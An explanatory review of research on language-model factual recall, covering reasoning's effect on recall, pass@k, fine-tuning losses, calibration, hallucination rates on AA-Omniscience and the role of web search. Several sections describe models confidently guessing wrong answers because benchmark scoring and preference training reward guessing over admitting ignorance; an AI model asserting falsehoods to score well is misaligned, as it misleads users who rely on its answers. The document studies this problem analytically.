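A model usually recalls more facts when it writes out intermediate text before answering, even if the question doesn't require reasoning. Models seem to store many facts that they can't produce immediately. But reasoning recovers few facts that the model didn't store during training, so storage still limits what it can recall.

### Stored facts and reachable facts

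If a model gives the wrong founding year for a museum, it may never have stored the year, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask for the same fact in several ways. The weights probably contain some information about the fact if the model can pick it from a list, give it when the question is reworded or translated, or produce it in a few of a hundred attempts.

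Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) built a test of this kind from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article up to the point where the fact appears, then having it finish the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A fact counted as stored if the model was mostly right on either storage task, and as known only if the model was mostly right on each of the four questions.

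By this measure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it.

The scoring rules exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all of the other four. If a model had an 85% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would be scored as having stored 98% of the facts but knowing only 52%. Results on questions about the same fact surely aren't independent, so the real distortion is smaller than in this example.

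The multiple-choice results avoid this problem. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer itself, it was right on 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. When models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. Rewording the questions made no significant difference.

Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the articles and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the first group and 84.6% from the second. But developers are likely to include even little-read Wikipedia articles in training, so these results don't show that models have stored 95% of facts that appear only in a trade manual or on an obscure web page.

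### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers can also ask the same question many times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k answers would include a correct one:

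pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

The table shows how pass@k grows for three values of p.

| Chance of a right answer per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

If reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer on each attempt from 2% to 20%, pass@1 rises by 18 points and pass@100 by only 13, because the model could already find the answer with enough attempts. If reasoning raises that chance from 0% to 2%, pass@1 rises by only 2 points but pass@100 rises by 87. An improvement in pass@k that persists or grows at high k therefore suggests that reasoning helps the model reach answers that were practically out of reach.

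Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. A model that knows only that a museum opened in one of 50 years has a 2% chance of guessing the right year on each try, so its pass@100 would be 87%. Questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as the name of someone's spouse, are less affected.

Repeated sampling can also miss facts that a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also trained a simple classifier to judge whether a proposed answer was right from a model's internal activity. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. This is closer to recognition than to recall, because picking the right answer from a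 set of candidates is easier than producing it, but the model may still have stored something useful about the answer.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models let users switch reasoning on or off, so researchers can test its effect without changing the weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for the manufacturer of a product, the author of a book, a musician's record label or a person's spouse. Each model answered every question 100 times with reasoning on and 100 times with it off.

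Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. In some cases, including Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. On a single attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. (The higher figures leave out a few questions from each set.)

Reasoning does not seem to help on SimpleQA Verified by breaking complicated questions into steps. Few of the questions are that complicated, and those few showed no larger benefit, although there were too few for a precise comparison. It also does not seem to help by making the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. Calderon and colleagues found that when models trained to reason had reasoning on, their answers to a given question were less varied and more consistently correct.

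The "off" setting may not remove all reasoning. According to *Thinking Inertia* (2026), models with reasoning switched off often still write out inferences before they answer open-ended questions. If that happened in these experiments, the true effect of reasoning is larger than the measured one.

### Why the extra text helps

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The filler contains no information, but accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. That is roughly three quarters or more of the gain from real reasoning.

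Repeating "Let me think." helped more than using it once, so the length of the text matters. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The remaining facts were enough for the model to name Birendra. Across both question sets, these short lists of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from reasoning, while filler of similar length recovered much less.

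Reasoning can go wrong when the model invents facts along the way. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce more mistakes in both the reasoning and the final answer. Among attempts at the same question, the difference was much smaller, but attempts containing false facts still had wrong answers more often.

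### Facts a model can reach in only one language

Translating questions can also reveal facts that a model has stored but can't reach. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 questions about Korean culture for *KoSimpleQA* and translated them into English. Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B answered 31.6% correctly in Korean and 8.5% in English. Reasoning helped it more in English, adding 6.8 points compared with 2.4 in Korean. Qwen3-32B, which did better in English, also gained more in its weaker language, with 2.0 points in Korean and 0.4 in English.

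Ko and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models express knowledge in their weaker language. The Naver result is poor evidence for this, because reasoning also cut the model's abstentions in English from 44.9% to 0.6%. The model got about 15.4% of the questions it attempted right with or without reasoning, so it may have scored higher largely because it attempted nearly twice as many. Qwen3-32B's result is cleaner because its abstentions hardly changed, but its gain is small. A third model, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, gained 0.4 points in English and lost 1.1 in Korean.

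Most of the gap between languages also remained with reasoning on. Naver's model then scored 34.0% in Korean and 15.3% in English, so it must have stored many facts that it still couldn't recall in English.

### Training a model to recall

Developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether this leaves models worse than they could be at recalling stored facts. They added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already reasoned by default. Recall on two sets of trivia and search-engine questions rose by 0.8 points on average. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell slightly in three models but rose by 1.2 points in GPT-5.2. The models apparently weren't reasoning as well as they could about facts, but the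 effect is tiny and the contrast with mathematics doesn't hold in all four models.

Training had a much larger effect. Ma and Hewitt trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, and rewarded correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The training also helped on question sets it hadn't used, so the model didn't just learn the answers to TriviaQA. Its score on MATH rose too, from 80.9% to 83.9%, but that gain disappeared when the prompt included the step-by-step cue. The trained model often just stated the right answer sooner, and its written reasoning didn't look much better.

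Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, also rewarded individual sentences in the reasoning. A sentence got a higher reward if the two things it connected often appeared close together in Wikipedia. This is a crude but useful sign of truth. In a sample of 700 sentences, 24% were correct when the pair never appeared together and 81% when the pair did so at least 20 times. The method, called CorVer, improved all six tested models on all five question sets. The average gain was 7.8 points on TriviaQA but only 2.3 on SimpleQA.

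A two-point gain can be large for a model that starts at 2%, so the last column gives the share of a model's misses that each method recovered. This is the rise in accuracy divided by the percentage of questions the model originally missed.

| Model and change | Test | Before | After | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning switched on | EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 56.9% | 21% |
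| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning switched on | SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 27.9% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on TriviaQA | SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained with CorVer | TriviaQA | 57.8% | 66.2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained with CorVer | SimpleQA | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2% |

Each change recovered a fifth to a quarter of the misses on the easier tests, but the two small models recovered almost none on SimpleQA, whose questions are more obscure. The simplest explanation is that these models had never stored most of those answers, though they may have stored some too weakly for these methods to reach.

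### Recall lost through fine-tuning

Further training can also make a model's recall look much worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Its TriviaQA score fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on the non-medical parts of MMLU rose from 64.8% to 65.5%. When they put the same TriviaQA facts into multiple-choice form, fine-tuning hardly changed the model's accuracy. They conclude that the model kept the facts but often couldn't produce them.

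Even that may overstate the damage. TriviaQA scores here required an exact match with an accepted answer, and the medical training had taught the model to follow each answer with an explanation. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the response. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. If the sample is representative, only about 5 of the 21 lost points had another cause.

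A recall score can therefore drop by a third while the model keeps nearly all the relevant facts and most of its ability to use them. This matters when comparing models, because developers fine-tune them differently and rarely publish the details.

### When reasoning makes recall worse

On TriviaQA, reasoning corrected some of the Qwen3 models' wrong answers but also replaced some right answers with wrong ones, according to *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026). When a model is unsure of a fact, thinking longer gives it no new evidence and may lead it to confuse one person or place with another.

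Reasoning can also make an answer less complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 models on 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. A model gets full credit only if it gives both answers. The best model did so on 52.4% of the questions and gave just one answer on nearly all the others.

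Reasoning raised the rate of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for gpt-oss-120b. In the Qwen3.5 family, models with at least 9 billion parameters gained up to 4.4 points, but the 4-billion and 2-billion models lost 0.4 and 0.6. Those losses are about four and seven questions, so they could easily be noise. Pan and colleagues do, however, give two examples of reasoning making an answer less complete, in which a model that had given both answers reasoned that one was the consensus and dropped the other. If the dropped date is a mistake, leaving it out may be good judgement, even though it counts against the model here.

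### What the gains say about general capability

These results somewhat support the view that recall reflects general capability. A recall score measures both how much a model has stored and how well it can search its memory, and writing out intermediate steps helps with recall as well as mathematics. For the strongest models and facts from Wikipedia, the main difficulty is now retrieving stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found that more than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures involved facts it had stored.

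However, the improvement doesn't depend much on skilled reasoning. Meaningless filler produced most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on a single attempt, and a list of related facts helps only a model that has stored those facts too. Reasoning also improves recall much less than it improves mathematics. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, letting gpt-oss-20b reason raised its TriviaQA score by 15 points and its MATH score by 55.

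Reasoning also helps less with facts that a model hasn't stored. In models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it hadn't stored. The second figure is less reliable for the strongest models because they had failed to store only about 40 to 110 of the facts. Storage limits smaller models more. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored and couldn't work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

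Which view better explains a recall failure therefore depends on the fact and the model. A large model has often stored the Wikipedia facts it misses, and better reasoning may bring them out. When a small model misses a long-tail fact, it more likely never stored it, as the separable-skill view predicts. Strong reasoning doesn't seem to make up for that, judging by o3-mini's low score on Li's recall test.

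## What does a confident wrong answer show that an admitted gap does not?

A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both leave the user without the fact, and recall accuracy scores them the same. But the wrong answer also shows that the model answered when it should have declined. Its developer may have trained it to guess when unsure, or it may be unable to tell which facts it has stored. Only that inability would be a weakness in general capability, and a single wrong answer seldom shows which explanation is correct.

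### Missing a fact and making one up

A model can lack a fact without asserting a falsehood in its place, though critics often call both failures "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

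Not knowing a computer scientist's birthday is an ordinary gap in knowledge of obscure facts. It is more surprising that the model gave a date at all, given the instruction. Since the three dates differ, the model probably assigned similar probabilities to many dates and sampled a different one each time. If it had given the same wrong date every time, a mistake in the training text or a confusion between two people would be a better explanation.

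Some confident errors don't involve a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. DeepSeek-V3's error is evidence about how the model counts letters, so it bears on reasoning more directly than a wrong birthday does.

### What calibration means

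A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives that the answer is right. Researchers can estimate it from token probabilities or from how often the model repeats the answer, or they can ask the model to state a number. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right.

A model's confidence needs discrimination as well as calibration to be useful. Discrimination means that the model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

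Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training on text tends to produce a basic form of calibration. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 60% to a group of texts that make up only 50% of what it is learning to predict. Scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training error, so training should remove most of the mismatch. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

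*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) provides further support, summarising earlier work in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. But these formats supply the candidate answers, so good calibration on them doesn't guarantee the same when a model has to produce an answer itself, such as a museum's founding year.

### Why models guess

A calibrated model can still generate many falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove this by linking two tasks, generating statements and judging whether statements are valid. They consider a collection made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then, approximately,

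share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the collection misjudged

If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also generate false ones. This relationship is subject to small corrections for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers relative to wrong ones. The second correction is tiny for a birthday because there are 364 wrong dates.

For arbitrary facts, the bound depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

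This explains why a model that lacks a fact so readily produces a plausible falsehood, but not why it still does so after training as a helpful assistant. A program with a small database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never assert a falsehood. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, but that proof counts any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, so it doesn't rule out a model that declines to answer when unsure.

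Kalai and colleagues attribute confident wrong answers to the way models are tested. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than none, as in an exam without penalties for wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still score it below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

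Training on human preferences may also encourage confident answers. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the language model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

The incentive argument convincingly explains why guessing is common, but it doesn't explain the differences between companies. Developers face much the same public tests, yet some recent models guess many times more often than others. Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, and 14 months later OpenAI's flagship was still among the models that guessed most.

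### When a guess pays

The right time to guess depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention earns 0, as in AA-Omniscience's net score. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the chance of being correct is greater than 50%. If the model is 40% confident, answering loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain, although under accuracy scoring it should answer.

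With a general penalty k, the expected score is p − k(1 − p), which is positive when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a tester can set

k = t / (1 − t)

because k/(1 + k) then equals t.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | any above 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for each question. Some versions of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, used to penalise wrong answers openly in this way. Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.

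In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues instruct models to admit when they don't know an answer, but don't tell them the penalty for a wrong one. A model that answers whenever it is 30% confident and one that waits until it is 90% confident could both be interpreting the prompt reasonably. Some of the difference in their hallucination rates would then come from the vague instruction.

Developers now have a reason to prefer caution, because the Intelligence Index includes the hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5.5 answers roughly 66 of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 17 wrongly. If it withheld ten of those answers, three right and seven wrong, it would lose 0.3 Index points for accuracy but gain about 1.1 for its lower hallucination rate, based on the weights Artificial Analysis publishes.

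### How often leading models guess

Hallucination rates vary widely among the leading models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The other rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave Astra's accuracy rank but no percentage, so the table shows limits for Astra based on its rank above Opus 5.5. The Opus figures are approximate, as are the Index scores for Astra and Argon, which are inferred from the reported gaps between models.

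| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at least 66% | at most 20% | about 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 66% | 17–18% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 50 |

Because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, it isn't the chance that a user will meet an error. Gemini 4 Carbon failed to answer 42% of the questions correctly, and it answered 11% of those wrongly:

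0.42 × 0.11 = 4.6%

Carbon gave a wrong answer to about one question in 22. About 7% of the answers it gave were wrong (4.6 out of 62.6), compared with about 20% for Opus 5.5. AA-Omniscience's questions are deliberately hard, so all these percentages should be much lower for everyday questions.

In this small group, the models that recall more also guess more when they don't have the right answer. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy in early November, fits the pattern. The accuracy and net score reported by Artificial Analysis imply that its hallucination rate is about 69%. Overall Index rank is a weaker guide to how often a model guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Carbon was only one point behind third place on the Index, close to models that guess about five times as often. Carbon would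 rank somewhat lower without the hallucination component, though, because its lower rate earns it about 2.4 more Index points than Astra's.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise because it has learned more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and declines 10. It makes no more errors than before, but its hallucination rate is now 67%. This may partly explain why Carbon's rate is higher than Argon's, since Carbon's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher.

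A model's rate can also change with the question set, so an exact figure means little unless the set is specified. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the older questions in September and 4% on the new version a month later. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Argon was by far the more cautious model on both versions.

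Larger models don't reliably guess less. Jackson and colleagues found that among open-weight models, accuracy consistently improved with size but hallucination rates did not. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, had a better net score than some comparable or larger models. Models with equal recall can also differ in how often they guess. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied on accuracy in the original results, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

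### A trained policy or self-knowledge?

If guessing is a policy set by training, a model's hallucination rate is weak evidence of its capability. A developer could lower the rate by rewarding abstention, much as an exam board can discourage guessing by changing the marking scheme. Alternatively, a low rate may reflect an ability to tell which facts the model has stored, and this ability may be part of general capability.

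Google's recent models provide evidence for both views. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. But accuracy was almost the same in Artificial Analysis's results, at 56% and 55%. The table adds Argon's September result. All three models answered the original AA-Omniscience questions, and the last column includes partial answers.

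| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | about 39% | about 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 22% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | about 8% | about 42% |

From the first model to the second, Google reduced wrong answers by about 16 per hundred questions and lost about one correct answer. A developer can therefore change the rate of wrong answers a lot without changing recall much, as the policy view predicts. The scores don't show how much training this took or whether the model became too cautious elsewhere, though Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index on its release.

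Gemini 3 Pro gave a right or wrong answer to about 95% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 78%. If the newer model had dropped answers at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. Instead, almost all the answers it dropped were wrong, so it must have been able to distinguish doubtful answers from the rest fairly well. Gemini 3 Pro may already have had that ability without using it, or the later training may have created it.

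The step to Argon seems to have lost more correct answers. If Argon had stored the same facts as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it withheld about five correct answers along with 15 wrong ones. The withheld answers would have been right only about a quarter of the time, well below the 50% needed to justify a guess under the net score. But Argon is a different and much more capable model, and it may have stored fewer of these facts.

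The companies' relative positions have also reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48% when Gemini 3 Pro's was 88%. Now Opus 5.5 is at 50% and Carbon at 11%. The question set has changed, but not enough to explain the reversal. Both companies' models became far more capable over this period, so the developers' choices explain the difference in rates better than general capability does.

A low rate by itself isn't evidence of self-knowledge either, because a model can get a very low rate by declining nearly every question. The lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, judging by its name. To show self-knowledge, a model has to decline the questions it would get wrong while still answering the ones it would get right.

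A better test, suggested by Kalai and colleagues, would ask models to answer only above a stated confidence and compare their accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. If a model answers the same questions at 50% and at 90%, either it isn't following the instruction or its confidence doesn't separate answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. If it answers fewer at 90% and gets at least nine in ten of those right, its decisions to answer track its actual chance of being right. This method largely removes differences in how readily models answer by default, which the published hallucination rates mix with differences in how well models assess their own answers.

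The same method could show whether calibration carries over to new tasks. Argon's caution on two versions of AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that it does, because both versions consist of short factual questions. A model that declines obscure questions about contract law might still confidently submit a faulty program. Kalai and colleagues propose adding stated thresholds to established tests such as SWE-bench, which would show whether a model that declines factual questions it would get wrong also withholds software fixes that would fail.

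### Deciding when to look something up

Self-knowledge is most useful to an agent that can check a fact before acting on it. Suppose a search costs c and reliably gives the right answer, while acting on a wrong answer costs L. If the agent's chance of being right from memory is p, searching is worthwhile when the expected loss from an error, (1 − p)L, exceeds c. That is the case when

p < 1 − c/L

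If an error is 20 times as bad as a search, the agent should search whenever its confidence is below 95%. An agent that is right 70% of the time but assigns 97% confidence will skip searches it needs. An underconfident agent will make many searches it doesn't need, wasting some time and money.

Jackson and colleagues argue on similar grounds that models with poor recall and low hallucination rates, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, may work well with tools, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. AA-Omniscience gives models no tools, so it can't measure how often they would search when they should.

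Guessing is also sensible in some of the work agents do. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that attempts that might fail are useful in coding. An agent can run a program it is unsure of and fix it if it fails, whereas a made-up court case may go unnoticed. A capable agent should therefore need less confidence to run the program than to give the citation. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly may still check the citation when it has a search engine, so its hallucination rate without tools is weak evidence that it would be unreliable as an agent.

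## How much does access to search change the picture?

Search makes up for most failures of recall when a question has a short answer that is easy to find online. With a search engine, small models can score almost as well as large ones on such questions. Bigger differences remain on questions that take many searches, even when no model could have known the answers beforehand.

### Five steps from question to answer

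Retrieval means finding outside text and using it to answer a question. It takes several steps, each of which can fail in its own way. Suppose a user asks an assistant when a small museum opened. The model first has to notice that it should search. It then writes a query, chooses which results to open, and reads those pages to find the year. Finally, it has to reconcile the pages with what it has stored, for example when it recalls 1962 but a page gives 1926.

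| Step | A typical failure |
|---|---|
| Noticing the need | The model answers "1962" from memory without searching |
| Writing a query | It leaves out the town and finds a museum of the same name elsewhere |
| Choosing sources | It relies on an outdated or careless page |
| Reading | It mistakes the year of the building for the year the museum opened |
| Reconciling | It keeps a wrong memory despite a good page, or drops a right one because of a bad page |

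Models differ greatly in whether they search when they need to. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 about news that appeared after their training, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. On most of the rest, it replied that it lacked the information instead of searching. The comparison between companies is loose because Mistral Small received an instruction discouraging needless searches and GPT-5 mini did not.

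Once a model does search, later steps such as writing the query cause more of the errors. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models and classified the causes of the wrong answers they gave after searching. On questions about older facts, 50–60% of these errors came from a poor query and 23–40% from poor sources. In only 11–17% of them, the model had found the right text but failed to use it, a category that includes both reading and reconciling errors.

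A second result from Kale supports this. On 288 questions about facts that had changed since training, such as who now heads a company, the models scored 61–71% with their built-in search. They scored 85–91% when a program instead ran a Google search for every question and gave them a summary of the top two results. The models could evidently use the text once a program had found it, though the two set-ups also used different search systems.

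Reconciling is a smaller problem, but it means that search can do harm. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on Kale's questions about older facts, they corrected about two thirds of the answers they had got wrong without search, but replaced 11% and 14% of their right answers, respectively, with wrong ones. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on riddles from many cultures by 11.8 points. One Swahili riddle asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway, and several models answered with the railway itself. Pages that match a riddle's words may reinforce the obvious association.

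### The same questions with and without search

The clearest comparison for a single model comes from DeepSeek's R1-0528. It answered 27.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, according to NVIDIA's copy of the developer's results, and 92.3% with search, according to DeepSeek. Search recovered 89% of the questions it had missed. By comparison, turning on reasoning recovered only 9% of the questions Gemini 2.5 Flash had missed on SimpleQA Verified, a similar benchmark.

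With search, the gap between small and large models almost disappeared on SimpleQA. In OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 90% and 88%. Without search, GPT-4o scored under 40% and GPT-4o mini lower still. SimpleQA is close to the best case for search, because its answers all came from the web. Scores around 90% also leave little room for a stronger model to score higher.

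Results on specialist questions are more mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) included questions that require looking up entries in the shipping industry's list of dangerous goods. Web search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9%, close to the scores of large models without search, but added only 5.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Search also multiplied the cost of a run by 45 for Mini and by 538 for Sonnet, so storing common facts in the weights can still save money.

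*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Retrieval raised the score of Google's open model Gemma 4 from 34.7 to about 49, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to about 64. The gap between them fell from 29 points to 15. Missing facts therefore seem to explain about half of Gemma's disadvantage. The other half could reflect weaker reasoning about fusion, or a failure to find the right papers.

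Kale also reports that the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini narrowed from 23 points to 6 with search. However, this comparison is unreliable, because the paper reports that GPT-5 got 76% of the questions right without search, while its counts of changed answers imply at most 47%.

The idea that search helps most where recall is weakest is older than these models. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues tested models on questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, making models larger did little, but giving them retrieved passages helped a great deal. For popular subjects, retrieval sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In later results too, search helps models little when they already know the material and a lot when they don't, provided the answer is easy to find.

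### Recall, search and grounding scored separately

Google's FACTS benchmarks measure recall and the use of outside text in separate tests. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported results for 15 models. The recall test has 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and which five open models all got wrong. The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which need several steps, and every model uses the same search engine. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a special status to a drug identified only by its number in a database. In the grounding test, a model writes a long answer using only a supplied document. (A fourth test concerns images.)

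| Model | Recall | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

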